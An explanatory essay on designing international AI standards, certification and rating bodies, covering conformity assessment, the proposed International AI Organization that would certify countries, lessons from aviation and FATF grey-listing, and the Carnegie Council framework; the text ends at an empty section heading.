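# Designing international bodies that set standards for AI applications and rate them

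## What standards, certificates and ratings do

Many people have proposed an international body that would set criteria for AI applications, test or rate applications against them, and get companies and governments to act on the results. An AI application is an AI product put to a particular use, such as a hiring tool or a companion chatbot. It is distinct from the underlying general model, which may be used in hundreds of unrelated applications. Similar arrangements already exist for medical equipment, industrial robots and environmental management, and the people who run them use a few terms with fairly exact meanings. Outsiders use the same terms loosely, so a firm with one kind of certificate can easily sound as though it has another.

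An example helps to distinguish standards, certificates and ratings. Suppose a small Canadian company makes a tool that reads job applications, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and passes the top fifth to a human recruiter. The company rents the underlying language model from a much larger firm and sells the tool in Canada, Brazil and South Korea.

### From a written requirement to a buyer's decision

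Someone has to write down what the tool should do before anyone can check it. A standard is a published document of requirements or methods agreed by a recognised body. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it mandatory. A standard for hiring tools might require vendors to measure how often their product rejects qualified men and how often it rejects qualified women, and to keep the two rates close.

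This is roughly the definition in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. The agreement calls binding documents "technical regulations" instead. It also excludes services, and a hiring tool sold by monthly subscription looks a lot like a service. In an opinion piece for the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), the law professor Shin-yi Peng expects AI products that bundle goods with services to cause growing legal uncertainty.

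Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that voluntary standards become binding once policymakers refer to them in regulation. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, gives the example of the treaty on safety at sea, which refers to product standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

Cihon also explains why some standards need enforcement and others don't. Phone makers want their phones to connect with everyone else's, so once a common standard exists, they have good reason to follow it. A polluter lacks that incentive because the pollution harms other people. The maker of the hiring tool seems to be in a similar position to the polluter, because its customer is the employer, while the person the tool wrongly rejects has no part in the sale and will probably never learn what happened.

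So somebody has to check. The general word for checking is conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of ISO and its electrotechnical sister body IEC, defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A lot depends on who does the demonstrating:

- When the vendor tests its own tool, the assessment is first-party. It stays first-party if the vendor brings in an outside consultant and controls the work.
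- When an employer tries the tool on last year's applications before buying, the assessment is second-party, because the assessor has a user's interest in the product. ISO and IEC put consumer groups here too and, less obviously, regulators who enforce consumer-protection law.
- Third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the tool.

Independence in this vocabulary means freedom from another party's control or authority. The definition doesn't cover payment, so a certifier that the vendor chooses and pays (an arrangement known as issuer-pays) can still count as a third party. Checking of AI by outside firms is also fairly scarce. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that the UK's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion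 of gross value added in 2024, with third-party firms a relatively small part of it.

The check has several steps. A laboratory might draw a sample of 2,000 old applications, run them through the tool and count the errors. This is testing, which determines some characteristic of the product by a set procedure. Testing alone doesn't settle whether the tool passes, so a reviewer then asks whether the sample and method were good enough, and someone decides whether the results meet the requirements. If they do, either the vendor issues a statement saying so, called a declaration, or an independent body issues one, called a certification. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes certification as written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. (ISO does not issue certifications itself.) Such a statement carries no legal guarantee of its own.

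Accreditation is meant for people such as an employer in Seoul who has never heard of the Canadian certifier. A higher body checks that the certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. ANSI's *ISO Management System vs Conformity Assessment Standards* explains that the standards for certifiers and laboratories cover competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Somebody must also check the accreditors, and the chain of checks more or less ends with accreditors assessing one another. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) maintains this arrangement worldwide. According to its *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), it took over on 1 January 2026 from two older bodies, one of which dealt with laboratories.

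Peer assessment makes mutual recognition possible, in which countries agree to accept one another's certificates without repeating the tests. UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". In practice, acceptance depends on regulators and purchasers writing it into their rules. Global ACI offers them a model clause for accepting certificates from any body whose accreditor has signed the arrangement, "for the relevant standard and scope". That condition is a major restriction, because if Brazil and Canada require different things of a hiring tool, even a valid Canadian certificate shows only that the tool meets the Canadian requirement.

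Setting standards and certifying tools changes very little unless somebody acts on the certificates. For example, a ministry may refuse to buy uncertified tools, an insurer may charge employers less for using certified ones, and a regulator may treat a certificate as evidence that the vendor took care.

### What exactly passed

If the Canadian company now advertises its product as "certified", a buyer should ask what was certified, since the certificate could refer to any of at least four things.

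An assessment might cover the application, meaning a particular tool with a particular use and scoring rule, or the underlying model, which the larger firm had tested for general safety. A model with excellent results can still make a bad hiring tool if the company gives it poor instructions or sets a badly chosen cut-off. Similarly, a tool's success at ranking accountants doesn't show how the same model would behave as a companion for lonely teenagers.

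The certificate might also cover the organisation. A management system standard sets out how a company should run its processes. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires organisations to establish roles, risk processes and loops of continuous improvement. ISO/IEC 42005, by contrast, sets out how to assess the impact of an individual system. A company can keep perfect records of its risk meetings and still sell a tool that works badly, while a two-person start-up with no paperwork might make a good one. The organisational certificate is some evidence of care, and careful firms probably make better products on average, but a certifier can grant it without measuring any product's error rate.

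Finally, jurisdictional certification assesses whether a country's rules and enforcement meet an international standard. It doesn't show whether a particular tool or vendor is good, because a Canadian tool can be bad even if Canada's laws are good, and an excellent vendor may be based in a country with no AI law.

Even a certificate for the right object covers only the conditions of the test. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), an early certification scheme from the certifier TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, explains that a test result predicts later performance if the test data and the data in use come from the same unchanging real-world process. If the tool was tested on two thousand English-language applications from Toronto, the result may not hold in Seoul, where the language is different and the layout of a CV and the credentials that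 matter very likely are too. Someone has to test the tool on Korean-language applications to find out.

A certificate can also stop applying because the product changes over time. ISO's example of inspection is the fire extinguisher, which needs regular checks but doesn't change between them. The WTO report contrasts such static products with AI products, whose properties change through software updates, new data and customisation by users. If the larger firm replaces the underlying model in March, the February certificate describes a tool that no longer exists. The employer can have a similar effect by moving the cut-off from the top fifth to the top twentieth.

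Most older schemes did not have to deal with products that change after assessment, or not this quickly. Reassessing after every update would be thorough but probably ruinously expensive for a small vendor. Periodic surveillance is cheaper but leaves updates unassessed between checks. A scheme could instead certify the company's procedure for handling updates, but that has the same weakness as organisational certificates. The WTO report cites researchers who want methods of continuous compliance, but gives little detail on how these would work.

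### Certificates and grades

A certificate records that a tool met the requirements. A rating is a graded judgement, such as a score, a level or an age category. Ratings give buyers more information than certificates when two tools both pass but one is much better, and they give vendors a reason to improve beyond the minimum. Rating becomes difficult when one grade has to cover several properties.

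An overall rating depends on how much weight each score gets, and testing cannot determine the right weights. Suppose two hiring tools are scored out of 100 for accuracy, fairness and privacy. Tool A gets 90, 60 and 60, and Tool B gets 70, 80 and 75. If accuracy counts for 60 per cent of the grade and the other two for 20 per cent each, A wins by 78 to 73. With equal weights, B wins by 75 to 70.

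| | Accuracy | Fairness | Privacy | Grade with accuracy at 60% | Grade with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| Tool B | 70 | 80 | 75 | 73 | 75 |

An average also lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. A buyer who sees only "78" can't tell that Tool A is mediocre on privacy, which may be the only property that matters under the law that applies to that buyer. A scheme can set a minimum for each property, or publish the separate scores next to the grade. Certificates that demand a pass on every requirement avoid this problem, but they don't show by how much a product passed. The catalogue by Winter and colleagues covers secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics, and its procedure ends in conformity or non-conformity, but they restricted it to low-risk applications of supervised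 learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples.

The weights in a rating become a political matter across borders. The WTO report warns that societies differ in what they mean by values such as fairness and human dignity, and in how much importance they give them. A single global grade for a hiring tool is therefore much harder to defend than a single global method for measuring its error rate.

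### Why do this internationally at all?

The simplest reason is duplicated testing. Without recognition across borders, the Canadian company pays three laboratories to find out much the same thing. Mutual recognition deals with this fairly well where the three countries have the same requirements.

AI rules often differ between jurisdictions. The WTO report cites a comparison by Fritz and colleagues of eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, including Canada, Brazil and South Korea. It found that governments had different priorities, used different requirements to pursue the same priority, and gave the same requirement a different scope. Humera Malik, who runs the industrial AI start-up Canvass AI, told a WTO workshop that these differences strain resources and make global reach difficult. Recognizing certificates doesn't help with this, because the rules themselves would have to become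 more alike.

Some states cannot test AI applications themselves. By the WTO report's count, about 30 per cent of developing economies had AI policy measures, and among the least-developed countries only Uganda did. Having a policy also doesn't give a state a laboratory with the staff and data to examine a hiring tool. The first objective of a workshop in the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* was to identify gaps in the world's capacity to test AI. The WTO agreement already requires members to help others set up assessment bodies, if asked and on mutually agreed terms. An international body could go further and do some of the testing, or at least share results that a small state could use.

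Cihon also worries that countries may compete to attract AI companies by weakening oversight. This is a reason for common minimum requirements in particular, since a voluntary label does little to prevent it.

### Four design questions

The designers of such a body have to decide who chooses the criteria, how to handle differences in culture and law, who checks applications and who pays for the checks, and what happens when an application fails.

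Fort describes a trade-off between responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise in choosing criteria. A group of ten mostly rich countries and the European Union scores high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, while a globally inclusive process scores the opposite on all three. These are Fort's judgements about safety standards for the most capable models, and they may not transfer to applications. Much of the expertise on hiring in Brazil is in Brazil, for example, so a wider membership could bring more knowledge as well as more legitimacy to standards for hiring tools.

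Trade law already makes some allowance for differences between countries. Under the code of practice in the WTO agreement, standards bodies should base their standards on international ones unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate, for example because they give too little protection or because of climate, geography or technological problems. Culture is not among the examples. Developing countries have more freedom, since under the agreement they aren't expected to adopt international standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. A new body could impose one criterion on everyone, agree on a common test and let each country set its own pass mark, or leave the contested subjects out. The last option is easy to negotiate but may exclude the issues people were worried about.

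Cihon reports that certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet there were over 360,000 such certifications in 171 countries in 2017. Firms will pay a lot for a certificate that improves their standing with regulators. But a small vendor of hiring tools has less to spend. If a public body pays instead, it needs a budget that governments will keep renewing.

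ISO/IEC define the formal statement that can follow an assessment as a statement of success, so a vendor that fails may have no certificate to show, and the public may never hear about the attempt. A published rating can expose a poor product, but only if the vendor can't decline to take part. Stronger consequences come from outside the scheme. National regulators, for example, punish violations when problems arise with the CE mark, which covers safety, health and environmental requirements for goods sold in the European Economic Area.

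## Certifying countries: the proposed International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. The IAIO would have no customs officers of its own, but certified member states could refuse certain imports from uncertified countries, so a bad assessment would cost a country money. The design comes from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where versions of it have operated for decades.

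### From minimum standards to import bans

The scheme would start with some states agreeing on minimum standards for how a government oversees AI. A few major players could be enough, according to Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan. From there it would go roughly as follows:

1. The founding states set up the IAIO, which develops detailed standards together with national regulators and AI companies.
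2. The IAIO assesses each state that wants a certificate. It checks whether the state has written the standards into law and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them.
3. Certified states ban the import or sale of goods if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified state.
4. Certified states may also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified ones.

The founders could also make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a country for breaking an agreement usually hurts the punisher too, so each state would rather leave the job to others, and often nobody does it. Under this condition, a state that keeps buying from an uncertified neighbour puts its own certificate at risk, so states would have to act together to stop the punishment rather than to start it. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version is harder to launch,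 and that the agreement might not survive if one of a few key markets left, because the others might drop the condition in turn.

Because the import rule concerns where an AI was trained, it could have odd results for a company like the Canadian maker of the hiring tool. If Canada and South Korea both held certificates, but the company rented its language model from a firm that trained it in a country without one, South Korea would have to bar the tool, however well it ranked Korean applicants.

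The proposal's standards mostly concern very large models. Trager and colleagues sketch a version with three kinds of national licence. A developer would need one for any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training effort). It would have to describe the data, training procedure and hardware to the regulator in advance. The company itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and compliance record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need a third kind, and would lose it if they rented computing power to unlicensed companies.

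The proposed certification would not assess whether a hiring tool is fair. Trager and colleagues chose large models because they expect states with very different values to agree at least on threats to public safety, and they would add other subjects only once a consensus exists. They think an international body could set standards for testing bias without needing many industrial secrets. States would still have to agree on what counts as bias, which could be difficult.

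### Why countries, and why only civilian AI

Secrecy is the main reason for certifying countries instead of companies. To examine a leading model properly, an inspector may need to see its algorithms, data methods and training settings. A company and its government would be very unlikely to show these to an international inspectorate with staff from rival states. Under the IAIO, American officials would inspect American companies, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese companies, and the international body would assess only how well each government carries out its inspections.

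National regulators can also use courts and fines, and they can act quickly. Trager and colleagues contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites itself but has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the process is slow and highly political. Certifying countries also lets each one choose any legal mechanism that meets the standard.

Many small states couldn't build a competent AI regulator, so the IAIO would offer to inspect companies at a state's request, while the state keeps the power to punish them. This could also make the state's oversight more believable. Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared its inspections to a lift company's and remarked that a sign from the building's owner wouldn't be as credible. Trager and colleagues expect shared inspection to cost a state less than running its own agency, but they leave open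 who would fund the IAIO.

The plan covers all AI except what states build under their own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. When Trager and colleagues wrote, private companies were producing most of the leading models. They cite estimates that in 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI and American firms about $47 billion. Arms control is slow and often fails, so they didn't want civilian rules to wait for it. They hoped that civilian standards would influence armies anyway, because military systems use much of the same technology. That seems plausible, but a state that dislikes the rules could easily avoid them by moving a project into its defence ministry.

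### Aviation and shipping

Civil aviation is probably the closest working model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards and audits how each government supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft. It doesn't license airlines or pilots itself.

The audit programme covers eight critical elements. Five of them concern what a state has set up:

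- basic aviation law
- detailed operating regulations
- an aviation authority with adequate powers and money
- qualified technical staff
- technical guidance and safety information for that staff

The other three concern what the state does with all this, namely licensing and certification, continuing surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems.

Auditors work through a long list of standard questions, and ICAO publishes the percentage of applicable questions that a state answers satisfactorily as its "effective implementation" score. Like an averaged grade for a hiring tool, the score can hide a serious weakness, such as a lack of inspectors. ICAO deals with this partly by flagging a "significant safety concern" when a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft properly.

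ICAO offers countries help after auditing them. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

Penalties come from national governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities, also against ICAO standards, and puts each country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 1 country can apply for routes to the United States. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't start new services, but they can continue existing ones at their current level under closer inspection. The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 and back to Category 1 in September 2023. Because the rating applies to the country's authority, the restrictions covered all Mexican airlines, however careful each one was.

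Other large markets also help enforce the ICAO minimum. China, for example, recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet it. Governments sometimes act without waiting for an audit, as Britain did in 2015 when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft and navigation improved greatly in those 75 years, so the comparison doesn't show how much ICAO's audits contributed. Aviation is also an easier case than AI, because a foreign airliner is easy to identify and no major power gains from lax safety in another country's airlines.

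Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits its member states. It has no enforcement powers, but other governments draw on its findings and can detain ships from a state that falls short of key standards or refuse them entry to their ports. Ships that have called at a non-compliant port may also face expensive inspections and delays, so even a country with few ships has a reason to comply.

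### Money laundering and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created, puts countries on public lists. Its 40 recommendations describe how a state should combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its assessors rate each country in two ways.

In a Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluation, assessors first check a country's rules against each recommendation. According to the Institute for Financial Integrity, they rate the country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They then judge how well the system works, using eleven "immediate outcomes". According to a guide from the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission, there are four levels of effectiveness, from high, where a country needs only minor improvements, to low, where it needs fundamental ones. Separate ratings are useful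 because a country can require companies to register their real owners but never check whether the entries are true. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to judge outcomes the same way.

FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives the thresholds at which poor results lead to a special review. Any one of them is enough:

- partial compliance or worse on 20 or more recommendations, although the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) puts the number at 15
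- partial compliance or worse on at least three of six core recommendations, which cover matters such as customer checks and record keeping
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the eleven outcomes, including two or more lows
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes

The country then has a year of observation to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the next steps are an action plan, a high-level political commitment to complete it, and a place on the grey list (Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority, 2025). The country reports regularly to a regional group of reviewers. Once it has finished the plan and passed a site visit, FATF's members decide by consensus whether to take it off the list.

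The black list is for countries that don't cooperate. At the end of October 2026 it held Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), a reprint of a US Treasury notice. FATF asks governments to take active countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only enhanced due diligence for Myanmar, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions. The grey list had 22 names in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Vietnam stayed on the list and was warned about slow reform, Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

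South Africa went through the whole procedure. FATF listed it in February 2023 and agreed a 22-item action plan with it. *South Africa exiting FATF greylist on 24 October 2025* (South Africa's National Treasury, 2025) describes 32 months of reviews, with outside help from the European Union, the United States, the World Bank and others. Reviewers visited at the end of July 2025 to confirm that the reforms would last, and FATF delisted the country on 24 October. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (FATF, 2025) gives the reasons, including a sustained rise in investigations of complex money laundering and better access to information about who really owns companies. South Africa's next full evaluation was due to start in the first half of 2026 and end in October 2027, and a poor result could put it back on the list.

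Syria and Yemen both committed to reforms in February 2010, and by June 2014 FATF had found that both had completed their plans at a technical level. But the security situation prevented FATF from sending a team to confirm that the reforms were in operation, and both were still on the list twelve years later, in June 2026. An AI body that insisted on seeing a regulator at work would have the same problem with countries at war.

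### What a listing costs

FATF doesn't call for enhanced due diligence on countries on its grey list, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks may still do so, because checking customers in a listed country costs more than dropping them.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, estimated the damage from quarterly data for 2000 to 2017. Their main regression covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. In simplified form it is

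$$y_{it} = \alpha d_{it} + x_{it}'\beta + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the capital flowing into country *i* in quarter *t*, as a percentage of that quarter's GDP. The variable *d* equals 1 in the quarters around a listing and 0 otherwise, *x* stands for the control variables, *μ* captures lasting differences between countries, and *ε* is the remaining error. The effect of a listing is *α*.

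Choosing the controls is difficult because countries on the grey list tend to have other problems that also put investors off. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate variables, including changes and interactions. To narrow them down, they used lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to pick variables that predict capital inflows and again to pick those that predict a listing, then included every variable from either run in an ordinary regression. The second run matters because a variable such as a credit rating might predict listings well but inflows only weakly, and leaving it out would bias the result.

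They found that inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, that is about $1.9 billion less in each affected quarter. About a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in their data had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The size of the estimate depends quite heavily on how many quarters count as "around" the listing:

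| Quarters on each side of the listing | Fall in inflows (% of quarterly GDP) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 1.5 to 8.1 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 2.6 to 9.0 |
| 3 (main estimate) | 7.6 | 4.6 to 10.5 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 5.2 to 11.2 |

Listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations, which is little evidence. To check whether this affected the result, Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the sample in three ways and found falls of between 6.3 and 7.5 per cent. A simpler analysis of the same flows showed a sharp drop at the listing and then a recovery.

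Most other research has found smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold cite Kudrle, who found little systematic effect in 38 tax havens, and Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who used bank payment messages and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. The newest estimate is also much smaller. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of publication. After a delisting, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

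The two papers partly measured different things. Kida and Paetzold's main window includes the three quarters before the announcement, when investors may already know that a listing is coming. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate what the formal listing adds to what investors already knew, so their estimate is probably the better guide to the effect of the list itself. Even their lower figure is a serious penalty, given that a listing carries no formal sanction.

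But a penalty can hurt without achieving its purpose. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results don't show any reduction in money laundering. Trager and colleagues note that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but this figure too measures compliance, not laundering, and they acknowledge that trends in laundering are hard to assess.

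The results also may not carry over well to AI. Grey-listing works through banks, which already have strong legal reasons to avoid illicit money. An employer in Seoul has no comparable reason to care where a hiring tool's model was trained, so the IAIO's members would have to create one by law.

### Would the trade bans hold?

Customs inspectors can't tell from a washing machine which AI model helped to design it, and a hiring tool that runs on a foreign server never passes through customs. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. They cite certified timber as a precedent. Wood from a well-managed forest looks like any other wood, so the Forest Stewardship Council's scheme certifies every company that trades it. Developers could similarly keep tamper-resistant records of where a model came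 from, and regulators in certified countries could rely on one another's checks.

The bans would probably work on a large vendor with contracts and a reputation to lose, but much less well on copied models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a small firm in a certified country could build a product on a stolen or openly published model, and its customers might never notice. The bans would therefore be least effective for small applications.

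These restrictions would also have to comply with trade law. WTO treaties allow members to restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, as long as the measure isn't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, with a separate exception for essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules that follow international standards, which the IAIO could supply. It is less clear whether the exceptions cover how a product was made as well as the product itself, and the IAIO's import rule is largely about the former.

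Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass the WTO's necessity test. They say a panel would consider how important the public interest is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They are confident that protection from AI risks counts as important. They think the measure's contribution and the availability of alternatives depend a lot on the exact design.

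The legal case for excluding whole countries seems weakest on whether less restrictive alternatives exist. A vendor in an uncertified country with an excellent hiring tool could ask why South Korea doesn't just test the tool. If the worry is a dangerous frontier model, South Korea can answer that a test at the border comes too late to replace oversight during training. That answer is much weaker for an ordinary application, so the case for exclusion seems better for very large models than for the hiring tools and companion chatbots built on them.

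### Who judges, and who stays out

Any body that can cut a country off from trade will attract governments that want to use it against rivals. FATF's numerical thresholds limit this, since a country can count its own bad ratings. But FATF delegations can also nominate a country over a specific threat, and final decisions need consensus, which gives a country's allies some influence. FATF's members suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, yet Russia was on neither list in June 2026. It's hard to tell from outside whether this is proper restraint, because the lists are about financial controls and not wars, or protection for a powerful country.

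Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO's board include members from leading AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society. They also note that a permanent secretariat, independent of the members, tends to make an organisation more credible. These precautions are sensible, but they don't remove the temptation, and the stakes would be higher than at ICAO, where the major powers mostly want the same thing.

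AI standards also go out of date quickly. Suppose a new algorithm makes training ten times more efficient. A model trained with 10²³ operations can then do what used to take 10²⁴, and it falls below the licensing threshold without anyone breaking the rules. To correct the threshold, the IAIO would have to learn about the improvement, which its discoverers have strong reasons to keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a new threshold without explaining the science behind it, much as the IAEA accepts intelligence reports without learning the sources. They concede that unexplained recommendations may persuade fewer people.

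Reassessing countries could be even slower than rewriting standards. FATF's current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. FATF can amend its procedures (FATF 2022) during a round, and did so in June 2026, but a country that passes early may go years without another full assessment. An AI regulator that was competent in 2026 could be far behind by 2031. The IAIO would need something closer to continuous monitoring, which would cost much more.

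The hardest problem is that the leading AI states may refuse to join. Trager and colleagues propose several inducements. These states could have reserved seats on the board, as the most advanced nuclear states do at the IAEA. Their own regulators would keep foreign inspectors away from company secrets, and their companies would face one set of rules instead of dozens. If they distrusted the IAIO's judgement, they could also run their own assessments, as the FAA does.

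These inducements seem unlikely to be enough unless the leading states want the scheme anyway. In the data that Trager and colleagues cite, the United States produced 16 significant machine-learning systems in 2022, Britain 8 and China 3. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban much of the AI that their own companies most wanted to buy, and they would probably give up first. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise found that the losses from grey-listing were concentrated in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Exclusion works best when large markets use it on smaller ones, as the G7 countries do through FATF, which they founded, and the United States does by closing its airports.

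The politics have also become less favourable since 2023. *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 paper on the governance of AI agents' identities, treats the American and Chinese action plans on AI and the foreign reach of the EU's AI Act as tools of geopolitical competition. Trager and colleagues allow for starting with a club of like-minded states, which would be quicker, but they recognise that outsiders might see the club's standards as illegitimate. A club that included the United States could still put pressure on most other countries, though it's much less clear that it could do so with China.

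### One body or several

The IAIO's name is older than the 2023 proposal. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper Erdélyi and Goldsmith first presented in 2018, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that states would found by treaty. It would begin as a forum for debate and take on more regulation as support grew. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought a regulator with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions would suit the problem better, because one country's AI policy affects others. They proposed starting with a forum because states guard their autonomy closely where national security is involved. Trager and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by leaving enforcement to national trade law. Their IAIO could be an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, rather than an intergovernmental body.

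Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international regimes to compare one central body with several smaller ones. A central body has more political weight, and governments can deal with one organisation more efficiently than with ten. But it may be slow and brittle, and if its founders get the structure wrong, everyone is stuck with it. They also describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, since strict rules deter states from joining and loose ones achieve little.

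The IAIO tries to avoid that trade-off by starting with strict rules and few members, then using trade to bring in the rest. Its success depends on the size of the founding markets, so its prospects look good if the United States, the European Union and China are all founding members, and poor if only one of them is. Cihon, Maas and Kemp were more cautious. They thought a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation, which they expected to continue for the time being.

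The work could also be divided among several institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four models: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set and monitor standards, a collaborative to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Existing bodies could take on some of these roles. The IAIO mainly matches the second model, and Trager and colleagues regard scientific panels and joint research as complements to it. This division would at least separate scientific advice from the body that imposes trade penalties.

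Fragmentation has continued. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes the situation in March 2026 as a "weak regime complex", a phrase it takes from Pouget and colleagues, in which UN, G7 and Council of Europe initiatives coexist. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) adds another body, also without enforcement powers. A company that sells in two countries with conflicting requirements has no international authority to turn to.

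## Intergovernmental bodies without enforcement powers: the Carnegie Council plan, the UN and WAICO

An international body without enforcement powers can still collect information, write model rules and get governments to talk to one another. Most of the global AI institutions that governments have set up since 2023 are of this kind. But few of them provide information specific enough to help a ministry choose a hiring tool.

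One plan that would offer it came in July 2023 from the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York non-profit, and the IEEE, a worldwide engineers' association that also publishes technical standards.

### Five components and one treaty

The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) drew on expert workshops that UNESCO and the ITU hosted in Paris and Geneva. It proposed five components:

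1. a neutral technical organisation that keeps track of which laws, practices and standards have won the widest acceptance
2. a "normative governance capability", meaning a body with limited enforcement powers that promotes compliance with global ethical standards
3. a toolbox for assessing and certifying conformity with standards
4. technical tools for auditing AI systems, free to everyone
5. a Global AI Observatory that reports on the AI systems in use

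In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue that only the second component needs an international treaty. Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen ran the Carnegie Council's AI programme, and the paper builds on the framework. They think the other four components can start as soft law, meaning non-binding norms, codes and standards. They also count an insurer's conditions for cover as soft law. The observatory would also benefit from a treaty, or at least a resolution, but they think it could start without one.

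Only the component that needs a treaty could make anybody comply, and the framework covers it only briefly. The framework suggests a "technology passport" to make assessment easier when a product moves between jurisdictions. This seems very similar to mutual recognition, and would presumably have the same limits where countries' requirements differ.

The first component, the technical organisation, would choose standards by how widely they are accepted, which is a poor measure of quality. A lax standard for hiring tools that a hundred governments accept would do better than a strict one that twenty accept. But acceptance may be the only test the organisation could apply without taking sides. Wallach and colleagues note that the Beijing AI Principles resemble other AI principles but use "harmony" where the others use "human rights". They expect such differences to cause little trouble within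 a country and more when an application crosses a border.

Under the framework, companies that develop AI systems or the tools for assessing them shouldn't carry out the assessments. They may advise on norms and help build tools, but they don't have the final say over the norms or their enforcement. The framework doesn't specify who would pay the assessors.

In April 2023 Reuel and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already argued in *The Economist* for a single international agency for AI, a neutral non-profit that would work with governments, companies and civil society on technical and political solutions. Marcus also took part in the Carnegie Council's workshops, though participants didn't necessarily endorse the framework. The five-part plan is easier to start than a single agency, because existing institutions could take on most of the parts.

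### A record of what other countries found

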